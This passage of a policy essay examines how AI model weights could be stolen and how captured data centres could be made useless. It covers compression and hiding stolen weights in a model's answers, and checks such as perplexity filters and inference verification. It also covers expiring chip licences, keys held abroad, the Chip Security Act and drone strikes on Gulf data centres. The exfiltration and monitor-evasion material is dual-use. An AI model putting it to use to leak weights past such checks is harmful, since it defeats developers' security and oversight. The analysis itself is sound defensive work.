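|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8 times | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14 times | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28 times | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5 times | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7 times | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11 times | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues conclude that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times with minimal loss. The smaller model's result roughly supports the lower figure, since it lost only 1.6 points when compressed 14-fold. The larger model did much worse, scoring below the uncompressed smaller model after an 11-fold reduction, so a thief would have done better to steal the smaller one. But the larger model got only 50 million tokens (word fragments) of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller model, and might have recovered further with more.

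The evidence for reductions of 100 times or more is weaker. It comes largely from Llama-3-70B, a larger model from Meta, whose weights stayed close to the originals even at 160-fold compression. But Brown and colleagues did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions. Larger models seemed easier to compress, judging by how close their weights stayed to the originals. That is a reason for frontier developers to worry, although the models tested were far smaller than theirs.

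The reductions are also measured from 16 bits per weight. Developers often run models at 8 or 4 bits, and a thief who copies such a file can compress it less. If the illustrative 2-terabyte file already uses 4 bits per weight, compressing it to 1 bit per weight makes it only four times smaller.

### From compression to transfer times

Brown and colleagues then estimate how long it would take to steal a model of 1.8 trillion weights, roughly calibrated to GPT-4. Their attacker has already broken into the server and can read the unencrypted weights, but has nobody inside the building. The defender checks that all outgoing traffic looks like normal output, so the attacker must hide the stolen data in the model's answers to fake customers. The time in days is

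*T* = *Mc* / (*ENs*)

where *M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* the fraction left after compression, *E* the output each user receives per day, *N* the number of fake users and *s* the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the daily chance of detection is *p*, the theft succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

The next table uses their highest values for the attacker (200,000 fake users and a tenth of the output), their 32-fold compression and their 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection. They call these order-of-magnitude estimates.

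| What each user receives per day | Time uncompressed | Chance of success | Time compressed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 0.2% | 188 days | 83% |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | Over 99% |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of audio | 6 days | 99% | 4 hours | Over 99% |

One image a day speeds up the theft about 50 times, more than the compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the language model from the machines that assemble the final output. The servers that hold the language model's weights would then send out only text, and could have a much lower cap than the service as a whole.

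The 0.1 per cent daily chance of detection is a guess, and the results depend heavily on it. If the chance were 1 per cent a day, the compressed text-only theft would succeed 15 per cent of the time instead of 83 per cent. Brown and colleagues also concede that they ignore the computing needed to compress the weights on the victim's servers, which the defender might notice.

The study's most important acknowledged omission is that greater activity may make detection more likely. Its fixed daily chance of detection implies that a thief should always send data as fast as possible, which is hard to believe. Suppose instead that the daily risk rises in proportion to the flow. Sending twice as fast then halves the time but doubles the daily risk, so speed makes no difference and only the size of the file matters. If a thief had a 5 per cent chance of getting the whole file out unnoticed, compressing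 it 16 times would raise that to 83 per cent. The omission therefore casts more doubt on the study's success rates than on its warning about compression.

### Changing the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues tested three defences that alter the weights. One trains the model a little more so that its weights have fewer regular patterns a compressor can use. This made the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress, though the results were noisy. If that meant a file 3 to 10 per cent larger, the day-and-a-half theft in the first table would take between one and four hours longer.

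Another defence is for the server to change the model's weights at regular intervals, in ways that leave its answers exactly the same, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. But an attacker can convert each piece to a standard arrangement before sending it. Brown and colleagues recovered a single layer this way with little effort, although relearning the whole model at once was much harder. They conclude that the defence is not enough on its own. Adding noise to the weights hindered the conversion, but it lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 per cent, and a skilled attacker could filter the noise out.

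Brown and colleagues found the third defence, forensic watermarking, the most promising. The developer makes tiny changes to selected weights to encode a 128-bit message, which can record when and where it made that copy. If the weights turn up elsewhere, the developer can read the message and work out which server they came from. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second on a single AI chip. The researchers could still recover the message without error after further training on 1.2 million tokens.

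The watermark was not tested against deliberate removal by a thief. The paper also reports no test on weights that had gone through the heavy compression described earlier, which might damage the mark. A watermark does not slow a theft, and the developer can read it only from the stolen weights themselves, not from the model's answers. It should therefore worry an intelligence agency that keeps its copy secret less than an employee who plans to leak a model or a criminal who plans to sell one. A mark that survives could also help a government justify sanctions.

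### Letting answers out

The main difficulty with a cap is that it must be high enough to let customers' answers through. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 post, estimates very roughly that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte. A reader's comment puts both the model and the daily output of a single data centre at between 1 and 10 terabytes. Under a cap of a terabyte a day, a thief who used the whole allowance could take the illustrative 2-terabyte model in two days. Customers would presumably notice that their answers had stopped, so a careful thief would have to use less of the allowance and take longer.

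Redwood Research originally hoped that limits could make theft over the network impossible. If all the answers a model gives in its lifetime took up less data than its weights, the developer could achieve this by capping the total data sent out. In 2024 Redwood's author estimated about a 25 per cent chance that limits could rule out network theft relatively cheaply, and a 60 per cent chance that they would be a useful defence even without ruling it out. A model that served customers for six months at a terabyte a day would send out about 180 terabytes, so ruling out network theft this way now looks unachievable for a popular model.

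Such a cap is more realistic for a model that a developer keeps for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues propose their cap only where the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and they want other controls elsewhere. To reduce what is sent, they suggest that the secure area could remove the model's intermediate reasoning, combine results before releasing them, or send out only a plan for an experiment that a weaker model outside then carries out.

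Developers can also compress the answers and lower the cap to match, which leaves less spare capacity for a thief. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) used small language models, each adapted to a topic, to compress chatbot text to about 9 per cent of its size with no loss of text. The cap could then be about one-eleventh as high. That would reduce the 180 terabytes to about 16 terabytes, which is still eight times the size of the illustrative model.

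They also tested a method that sends only ten bits per answer, though it is not ready for customers. A weak model outside the cap drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it, and a strong model inside replies. Depending on the test, the weak model then corrected between 7 and 72 per cent of the answers that it had got wrong but the strong model had got right. But much of the improvement came from making the weak model check its work. On one set of school maths problems, it corrected 23 per cent with the strong model's help and 19 per cent when it answered its own questions.

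### Checking the answers

The developer can also inspect outgoing data. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* describes a simple filter that flags answers to which a language model assigns low probability, but a careful thief can hide data in text that reads naturally.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter check. A model chooses each word using random numbers, and anyone with the weights, the customer's request and the same random numbers can repeat the calculation. The developer logs every exchange, and a separate trusted server reruns a random sample. If an intruder has changed words to carry hidden data, the rerun will usually not match the logged answer. The check takes less computing than writing the answer did, because the server can check all the words at once.

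Rerunning a model honestly does not always reproduce its output exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. About 2 per cent of tokens could come out differently, and a thief can hide data only in the choice of those tokens. On Qwen3-30B, the largest of the four open models tested, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1 per cent. The estimated time to steal a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out a terabyte a day would rise from one day to more than 200.

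For the illustrative 2-terabyte model, the same limit would allow at most 5 gigabytes of hidden data a day, or about 58 kilobytes per second. This is just under the 63 kilobytes per second at which stealing the uncompressed weights would take a year. Sixteen-fold compression would cut the time to 25 days, and hundredfold compression, if it works, would cut it to four. The check slows a theft, but someone still has to respond to the alarm to stop it.

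It also requires that the intruder cannot edit the logs, cannot predict the sample and has not broken into the checking server. The tests covered only text. If each site has its own limit, a thief who has broken into several could take a different part of the model from each, so the developer has to add up the flow from every place that holds the weights.

### Routes around the cap

A network limit does not stop someone from carrying out a drive. An employee who walks out with the 2-terabyte model in ten minutes moves it more than 3,000 times faster than the covert connection in the first table. Redwood Research proposes giving the data centre a single entrance, searching everyone who leaves and never letting equipment out. The SL5 standard allows encrypted disks for large transfers, but a thief who takes one also needs the key to read it.

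A cap on the outbound data rate does little to protect small files. Companies often adapt a model with an add-on that holds only the changes, which may be no larger than 100 megabytes. At 63 kilobytes per second, it would leave in less than half an hour. The code and notes that describe a training method are also small enough to leave quickly. Nor does the cap stop distillation, which is training a new model on the outputs of an existing one.

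An intruder may not need to move the model. Redwood Research points out that someone who controls the servers could run it there without monitoring, though the owner would probably notice before long. An army that has captured the site doesn't need to worry about being noticed. It can unplug the device that enforces the cap, or leave it in place and use the model inside the building.

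## Making captured hardware useless

Limits on outgoing data help only while the owner controls the building. After a seizure, encryption keys kept in another country can still deny the captor the weights, and chips that need regular permission to run can deny it most of the computing power. These measures can deter a seizure only if the would-be captor knows about them in advance and wants the site for what is inside.

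### Soldiers and governments

An army can seize a data centre within hours, and the owner will know at once, but a host government can also take control gradually through permits, taxes and data laws, and may never need to send anyone to the site. Brookings notes that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws do not always suit American interests.

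| | An army | A host government |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Gets those that survive the fighting | Gets all of them, in working order |
| Weights | Gets whatever the machines hold unencrypted when soldiers arrive | Gets the same, plus anything the company later decrypts under orders |
| The service | Probably gets nothing, since the operator will stop it | Gets a working service if the company complies |
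| Bargaining power | Holds captive staff and can threaten to wreck the site | Controls permits, power, local staff and the company's other business there |
| Keys held abroad | Lacks them | Lacks them, but can press the company to hand them over |
| Updates and spare parts | Loses them at once | Keeps them until suppliers or their governments stop deliveries |
| Skilled staff | Has few, unless it captures them or brings its own | Has many local employees, who must obey its laws |

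The host government usually ends up with more bargaining power than the owner. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Buildout*, a law firm's guide for investors, explains that governments compete to attract a project before it is built. Afterwards the owner cannot move a campus that depends on one grid connection, one water system and one set of permits, so the host can demand more. Brookings calls this kind of dependency structural leverage and warns that a host could use it in a diplomatic dispute about something else. A host may therefore gain most by threatening to seize a cluster without ever doing so. Making the hardware useless to the host weakens that threat but does not remove it, because the owner would still lose the cluster.

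A captor may also want to move the chips, for instance because it expects a counter-attack. Processors such as Nvidia's H100 are portable enough to move, but the captor would have to find power, cooling and networking for them elsewhere.

### The "broken nest" precedent

The best-known proposal for deterring an invader by threatening to destroy what it would capture concerns Taiwan's chip plants. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) argued that the United States could no longer count on defeating a Chinese invasion of the island. A Chinese analyst had told them that China's military aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected American and Japanese forces to need 24 to respond. McKinney and Harris suggested that Taiwan and the United States threaten to destroy the plants of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips and was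 China's most important supplier. Even a successful invasion would then cripple China's technology industry.

McKinney and Harris call this deterrence by punishment, because China would lose chips it was already buying. Disabling a captured compute cluster is closer to deterrence by denial, because it mostly keeps the captor from gaining compute it didn't have before.

The threat is hard to make credible because Taiwan would be destroying the centre of its own economy when it might already have lost the war. McKinney and Harris propose an automatic mechanism that would act once an invasion was confirmed, public commitments by Taiwan's leaders, and plans to evacuate the engineers who run the plants. They also cite Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron ore mines during the Second World War to deter Germany. An automatic mechanism leaves no later decision for an enemy to influence, like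 the general's burnt bridge in Schelling's example, but a false alarm would destroy the plants for nothing.

Critics doubt that the threat would change China's decision. Cliff (2022), in the US Army War College podcast *Broken Nest*, notes that China exports more than $600 billion of goods a year to the United States and Japan, nearly 5 per cent of its economy. A war would probably end that trade anyway, so losing the chip plants would add relatively little to China's losses. Cliff also thinks that Taiwan's value to Beijing is almost entirely symbolic, so it is impossible to calculate how large a loss would deter China. He still considers the proposal worth taking seriously, since any added loss helps, but would not rely on it.

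The threat to destroy TSMC's plants also hurts Taiwan, which it is meant to protect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that it lets Chinese propagandists portray the United States as willing to sacrifice Taiwan, which could weaken the public's will to resist. SOAS China Institute's *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (2023) judges that a campaign built on the proposal partly succeeded. Some American statements helped the propagandists. Elbridge Colby, whom President Trump nominated to a senior Pentagon post, had said that Taiwan should not be left to decide whether to destroy the plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan*. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* adds that Taiwan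 needs advanced chips for its own missiles.

Cliff's objection applies to armies that seize data centres. A state that invades its neighbour is unlikely to be after a compute cluster, so making the cluster useless will not prevent the war. Doing so may lead the invader not to commit troops to that site, and it limits what the invader gains. The objection is much weaker when a host government is considering expropriation, because the cluster is all that government wants.

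A threat to disable a data centre is also easier to believe than a threat to destroy a chip plant, because carrying it out would do less harm to the party making it. The data centre's owner can erase keys or lock chips without physically destroying anything, and can restore them if the site is returned. The host loses a service and perhaps an investment, but not an industry it spent decades building.

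The Council on Foreign Relations considers it unnecessary to destroy captured chip plants, because they would soon fail without American machinery and support. This argument is less reassuring for compute clusters, because installed AI chips can run for years without the constant specialist attention that a chip plant needs. At an illustrative failure rate of 5 per cent a year, a captor that could replace none of its chips would still have 86 per cent of them after three years. The chips would be out of date by then, so cutting off spare parts would not make the cluster useless in time.

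### Seven measures

The next table gives a plausible version of each measure. The times are rough and depend on the design.

| Measure | Trigger | Time to take effect | Who decides | False alarm or cut cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siting sensitive work at home | A decision before construction | Years, and as long to reverse | The developer, or its government through export rules | No effect |
| Contracts and operator nationality | A breach or seizure | Days to suspend a service, years to win compensation | The operator, its home government, arbitrators | A mistaken suspension interrupts customers; a cut cable may delay the order |
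| Keys held abroad | A machine asks for a key | At once for new requests | Key custodians outside the host country | Machines that have a key continue; others wait |
| Attestation | Every request for a key | Seconds | A server applying the developer's rules | A wrong reading blocks one machine; a cut cable blocks all new requests |
| Expiring licences | No renewal arrives | Hours to months | Whoever signs the renewals | An outage longer than the licence stops the cluster |
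| Tamper response | Sensors detect interference | Less than a second | Nobody; the device acts alone | A false alarm erases its secrets; a cut cable makes no difference |
| Remote disabling | Someone sends a command | Seconds to minutes | Whoever holds the signing key | A mistaken command stops working chips; a cut cable blocks the command |

### What to keep at home

The surest way to keep a captor from getting a model is to store no copy of it at the site. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying less powerful computing to other partners. Such partnerships can be large. The American agreement with the United Arab Emirates includes plans for a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

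Brookings notes that training can happen almost anywhere, while companies prefer to answer users' requests from nearby because distance causes delay. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a user 5,000 kilometres away waits at least 50 milliseconds longer per exchange. This delay matters for live speech and robot control, but hardly at all for a written answer that takes several seconds. A developer could therefore serve its newest model from its home country and put only older ones in riskier countries. If training costs fall fourfold each year, the rate Ord cites, seizing a model a year behind the newest would save a captor only a quarter as much in training costs.

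Developers that are short of electricity have a strong reason to accept foreign sites. Brookings reports that grid connections take years in parts of the United States, and that new data centres face local opposition, county moratoriums and, in some states, bills that would impose statewide moratoriums. Other countries offer abundant energy and quick permits. A January 2025 US rule restricted where companies could store weights, but *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes it as effectively dead, so developers make most decisions about location themselves.

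### Operators and contracts

When a foreign company runs a data centre, the company's home government has some influence over the site. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operate 18 per cent of the projects, but those projects account for 48 per cent of the total investment, and for 56 per cent of the investment in projects with reported AI uses. These estimates are rough, because the study could not identify an operator for more than a third of the investment.

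The American government can order these operators to stop serving a customer or to refuse a foreign demand. Richardson and colleagues stress that this legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on enforcement and the company's cooperation. The host country has its own claim over the same building, and its police are closer. A local manager who receives contradictory orders from two governments will probably obey the one that can arrest him. The operator's nationality is therefore most useful for actions that people outside the host country can carry out, such as withholding a key.

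Contracts can specify who may enter the site, when the operator may suspend the service and who owns the hardware if the arrangement ends. If a host government breaks its commitments, an investment treaty may let the foreign investor bring a claim before an international tribunal. Quinn Emanuel counts at least 2,608 such agreements in force. Many protect against both outright seizure and indirect expropriation, such as when a government arbitrarily revokes a permit and makes the investment worthless. Coverage depends on each treaty's wording, and governments keep some room to regulate for national security.

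The usual remedy for a seizure is money rather than the return of the site. The prospect of paying compensation can make a host hesitate, but payment comes late, if at all. If a host seizes a cluster worth $10 billion and expects a 50% chance of having to pay for it in full, its expected gain is still $5 billion. Compensation also does little for a developer whose weights have been taken, since no tribunal can restore its exclusive control of them.

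### Keys outside the country

A developer can encrypt the weights stored at a foreign site and keep the key on a server in its home country. Each machine at the site requests the key whenever it starts. The server checks the request and sends the key in a message that only the protected area of that machine's processor can decrypt. If the site is seized, the key's custodians stop answering requests, and a captor who takes the disks cannot read the weights.

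Machines that are already running when an attack begins are harder to protect because they hold the key and the decrypted weights in memory. The operator should order them to erase both at the first warning. Designers can also make each key expire after, say, an hour, so that a machine that gets no new key erases the weights itself. A captor who wants the weights also has to keep the power on throughout the fighting, because ordinary memory soon loses its contents without electricity and the machines cannot reload the weights without the key.

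During that hour, the weights depend on confidential computing for protection, and chip makers' guarantees do not cover physical attacks. Shorter-lived keys give a captor less time to attempt such an attack.

When the threat is a host government, the location of the people who hold the decryption keys matters more than the encryption. Police can force local employees to do anything they are able to do, so none of them should be able to release a key. This also protects the employees if the host knows they can't release one, because threatening them would achieve nothing. The host can still pressure the parent company by threatening its other business in the country, but the company will find it easier to refuse if its own government has made handing over the key illegal.

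Keeping keys abroad does not protect the chips, because a captor can wipe the disks, install an open-weight model and use the whole cluster.

### What attestation can and cannot detect

Before the server releases a key, it can require attestation, cryptographic proof of a chip's identity and software. Much of the technology already exists. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, which summarises a report in The Register, Nvidia puts a digital certificate in each data-centre processor at the factory. The company's monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, collects readings such as power use, temperature and network delay, signs them using the certificate, and sends them to a checking server, which can confirm that they came from that chip.

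If a captor installs altered software to copy the weights, attestation should reveal the change and the server will refuse the key. But if soldiers occupy the building and touch nothing, every check will succeed, because the chips are genuine, the software is unmodified and the machines are where they should be. The server therefore needs other evidence that the owner is still in charge, such as a daily confirmation from staff that includes a secret signal if they are under duress. People outside the country also need the authority to stop key releases based on news reports, without waiting for a technical alarm.

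### Licences that expire

To make captured chips useless as well as the weights, a manufacturer could build the chips to run only with a valid licence, a short signed message that expires. The chips would stop working once renewals stopped, so the owner could disable them by doing nothing. The owner wouldn't have to send a command through a cable the captor has cut, or decide in the middle of a crisis to destroy something valuable. This makes the threat more believable than one to blow up a plant.

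Suppose each licence lasts for a time *L* and the chips fetch a new one at intervals of *R*. A captor can then use the chips for between *L* − *R* and *L* before the licence expires. An accidental outage, such as a cut cable, does no harm if it is shorter than *L* − *R*. A designer therefore cannot make the chips tolerate longer outages without also giving a captor more time to use them.

The table applies this to the earlier illustrative cluster, which costs $10 billion and is useful for five years. If licences are renewed hourly, the licence length is also roughly the longest outage the cluster can keep running through.

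| Length of licence | Most computing the captor gets | Share of the cluster's value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $1.4 million | 0.01% |
| 1 day | $5.5 million | 0.05% |
| 2 weeks | $77 million | 0.8% |
| 3 months | $490 million | 5% |

Even a three-month licence would deny a captor 95 per cent of the hardware's value, so chip licences can be long enough to outlast almost any accident. A state that seized the cluster, got two weeks of computing and faced an even chance of a $10 billion compensation bill would lose heavily on average. The weights need a much shorter limit, because two weeks with running machines would give a captor plenty of time to try to extract a model, and the licence's expiry would not undo a successful extraction. A sensible design would have the keys to the weights expire after an hour and the chip licences after a few weeks.

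A renewal is tiny, so if the cables were cut, the owner could still send it by satellite or have someone carry it in on a memory stick. A captor with the same satellite dish could not forge the signature.

The captor could also demand licence renewals in exchange for releasing captive staff or leaving the building undamaged, so the people who sign renewals should follow a rule set beforehand and have no power to make exceptions. Or it could attack the licence check. Turning back a chip's clock might keep an old licence valid, although a designer could prevent this by licensing a fixed amount of computing instead of a period of time. As an illustration, if defeating the check took an hour of physical work on each chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would need about 50 person-years of work. However, a flaw in the software that performs the check could unlock every chip at once.

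### Tamper response

Tamper response protects against a captor who opens the machines. Sensors in a sealed device detect drilling, an opened case, or unusual voltages or temperatures, and a small battery lets the device erase its keys even without external power. Tamper response works without a network connection or a human decision. But it doesn't stop a captor from using the device unopened, so it works best together with keys and licences that expire.

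The main drawback is false alarms. If each of 100,000 devices had one false alarm a century, the site would average nearly three a day. If an alarm only erases keys, the owner can check the device and load new ones, though a large training run may have to restart from its last saved checkpoint. If each alarm destroyed a $30,000 chip, the owner would lose about $30 million a year without any attack. The response should therefore erase secrets and leave the hardware intact.

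Technicians also have to open machines to repair them, and if they can turn off the sensors, a captor can force them to do so. Authorisation for repairs should therefore come from abroad, although this slows maintenance. Manufacturers have yet to develop adequate tamper resistance for AI chips.

### Remote disabling

The simplest way to disable a chip is by remote command, and some chip-making equipment reportedly has this feature already. In 2024 Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, reported that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, could remotely shut off its machines in Taiwan (carried in Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready*). The machines need regular servicing and updates, which give ASML the access it would need to force a shutdown.

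AI chips, by contrast, can work without such regular contact. An army that knows about the command will cut the cables before the owner can send it, unless the owner acts before the army arrives. That means disabling a working cluster because of a warning that may be wrong, at a cost of $5.5 million for each idle day in the example above. A reversible command lets the owner act on a doubtful warning, whereas people will hesitate to send a permanent one until it is too late.

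Remote disabling works better against a slow seizure than a fast one. A host country that is taking over a site through the courts may want the service to continue, in which case it has to leave the network connection open. The owner can then disable a few machines as a warning. But the host country can respond by seizing the owner's other property, and its hospitals or banks may depend on the same cluster.

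### The Chip Security Act

American law does not yet require any of these features. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers from diverting advanced chips to China, has come closest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million by 2031.

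The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking the location of exported AI chips or monitoring inventories of them. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package as of 5 December, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

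Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) explains that the Chip Security Act allows on-site inspections, sworn statements by companies, or signals that a processor sends when it connects. It also notes that the Act would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. An earlier version would have had the Commerce Department study tamper detection and possibly require it later, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

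One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a trusted server at a known place sending a message, which the chip answers with proof of its identity. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light.

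Nvidia has begun introducing location checks without waiting for the law. On 30 November 2026 it said that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 processors, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not announced any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, the tool is a lightweight program on the customer's servers and has no remote off switch. Anyone who seized the servers could delete it, and although the missing reports would alert Nvidia, the chips would keep working.

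Location checks help against a thief who removes portable chips, and the owner can see where the chips went if they reconnect. They do little against a captor who stays in the building, because the chips have not moved. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who sponsors the Act, plans to go further with a bill in 2027, Infobae reports. It would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before going online. If those licences expired, the law would provide most of what an owner needs to make a captured cluster useless.

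### Who should be able to switch off a chip?

Supporters of such features see them as protection against theft, like the lock on a stolen phone, and as a source of influence over countries that host American chips. They also doubt the industry's claims that the technology is not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays Foster's account that Nvidia representatives told him, though never in writing, that they could of course track chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, says working prototypes of location checks already run on H100 chips. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that a check need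 not be impossible to evade, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

Nvidia has objected most strongly to features that disable chips. In August 2025 it said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A licence that the contract describes openly is not secret, so that part of the objection does not apply to the proposals above. The rest is serious, because whoever stole the key that signs disabling commands could stop every chip that accepts those commands, including chips in American data centres. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress’ proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* makes a similar complaint about location checks, but a flaw in a program that only reports where a chip is should do much less damage.

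Buyers worry about who will use the switch. 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over suspected tracking features in its H20 chips, though the company denied that they had any. A friendly government that pays for a national cluster also does not want Washington to be able to turn it off during a trade dispute. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that even a tracking mandate would suggest growing American control and damage trust in American technology. If enough buyers moved to Chinese chips, the United States would lose the influence the feature was supposed to provide.

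If chips need signed renewals to keep running, each site could have its own signing key, so that a thief who stole one could stop only one cluster. Chips that missed a renewal could slow down over several days instead of stopping at once, which would give engineers time to correct a mistake. Control of renewals could also be divided among the host, the operator's home government and an arbitrator in another country, with any two able to approve one. This would prevent Washington from shutting down a cluster alone and a host that had seized the site from keeping it running alone. The arrangement would require an arbitrator whom both governments trust, and it would have to be in place before the chips were shipped.

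## When a rival would destroy what it cannot take

Encryption and expiring licences help deter attackers who want a cluster for its models and computing power. But a rival that mainly wants its opponent to fall behind may be satisfied with destroying the site. Security against theft can then change the kind of attack a developer faces without making the developer any safer.

### From theft to sabotage

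Suppose a rival state can either steal a model or sabotage the cluster that trains it. The break-even rule applies to each option separately, with its own chance of success, prize and cost, and the rival chooses the one with the higher expected net gain. In this illustrative table, a theft costs the defender $2 billion and a wrecked site $5 billion.

| Rival's option | Chance of success | Prize to the rival | Cost and expected penalty | Rival's expected gain | Defender's expected loss |
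|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, weak security | 50% | $2 billion | $50 million | $950 million | $1 billion |
| Theft, strong security | 2% | $2 billion | $50 million | −$10 million | $40 million |
| Sabotage | 80% | $1 billion | $500 million | $300 million | $4 billion |

The rival steals the model when security is weak, but turns to sabotage when strong security makes theft unprofitable. This raises the defender's expected loss from $1 billion to $4 billion. To deter sabotage as well, the defender would have to cut the chance that it succeeds to below 50 per cent or add more than $300 million to the expected penalty.

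A state that is losing an AI race and cares about its rank is the most likely to turn from theft to destruction. A state that can distil the model may settle for a distilled copy. A criminal gang would gain little from destroying a data centre, though it might threaten to do so to extort money.

Theft can also come before sabotage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consulting firm Gladstone AI, describes a scenario that national security professionals considered a real possibility. An American company gets close to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. China copies what it needs, then quietly sabotages the company while Chinese developers finish building superintelligence. In this scenario, stopping the theft may also delay the sabotage, because a state that hopes to copy a developer's research has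 a reason to let the research continue. The state loses that reason if it gives up hope of copying the research.

### The strikes in the Gulf

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded with missiles and drones against Gulf countries that host American forces. Drones attacked three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain in the early hours of 1 March, according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). Brookings reports that Iranian state media claimed the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

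The physical damage was moderate but the disruption extensive, from banking to consumer services, according to CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. On 11 March a strike also hit a data centre in Tehran linked to Iran's Bank Sepah.

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that a fire or power cut in one does not stop the others, but an attacker can hit several at once. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the war disrupted three zones in the UAE and that AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain in April. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, cruise missiles later struck the Bahrain site, which Iranian state media described as "destroyed".

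The sites were still mostly offline in September. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already restored their work elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach. AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE but gave no date for reopening. It said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

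AI developers guard against theft by keeping few copies of their weights, but a developer with only one copy could lose a model that cost billions of dollars if a rival destroyed it. An encrypted backup in another country, with its key held somewhere else, would reduce that risk without giving a thief much more to steal.

The attacks also affected investment. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, and showed a map of its supposed location. The cluster is the first gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus. The Emirati government is now redesigning the campus, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus but had signed no lease by September. The war can't be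 the only reason it hadn't signed, because nearly ten months passed between the announcement and the first strike.

### Cheap weapons and expensive targets

A gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). That would buy a million drones at an illustrative $50,000 each. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* mentions an eleven-gigawatt development in Texas, which would cost $550 billion at $50 billion per gigawatt.

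These comparisons exaggerate the attacker's advantage, because one drone damages only part of a site and many never arrive. But even if defenders shot down nine drones in ten and each of the others did $100 million of damage, the attacker would spend $500,000 per hit and do damage worth 200 times that amount.

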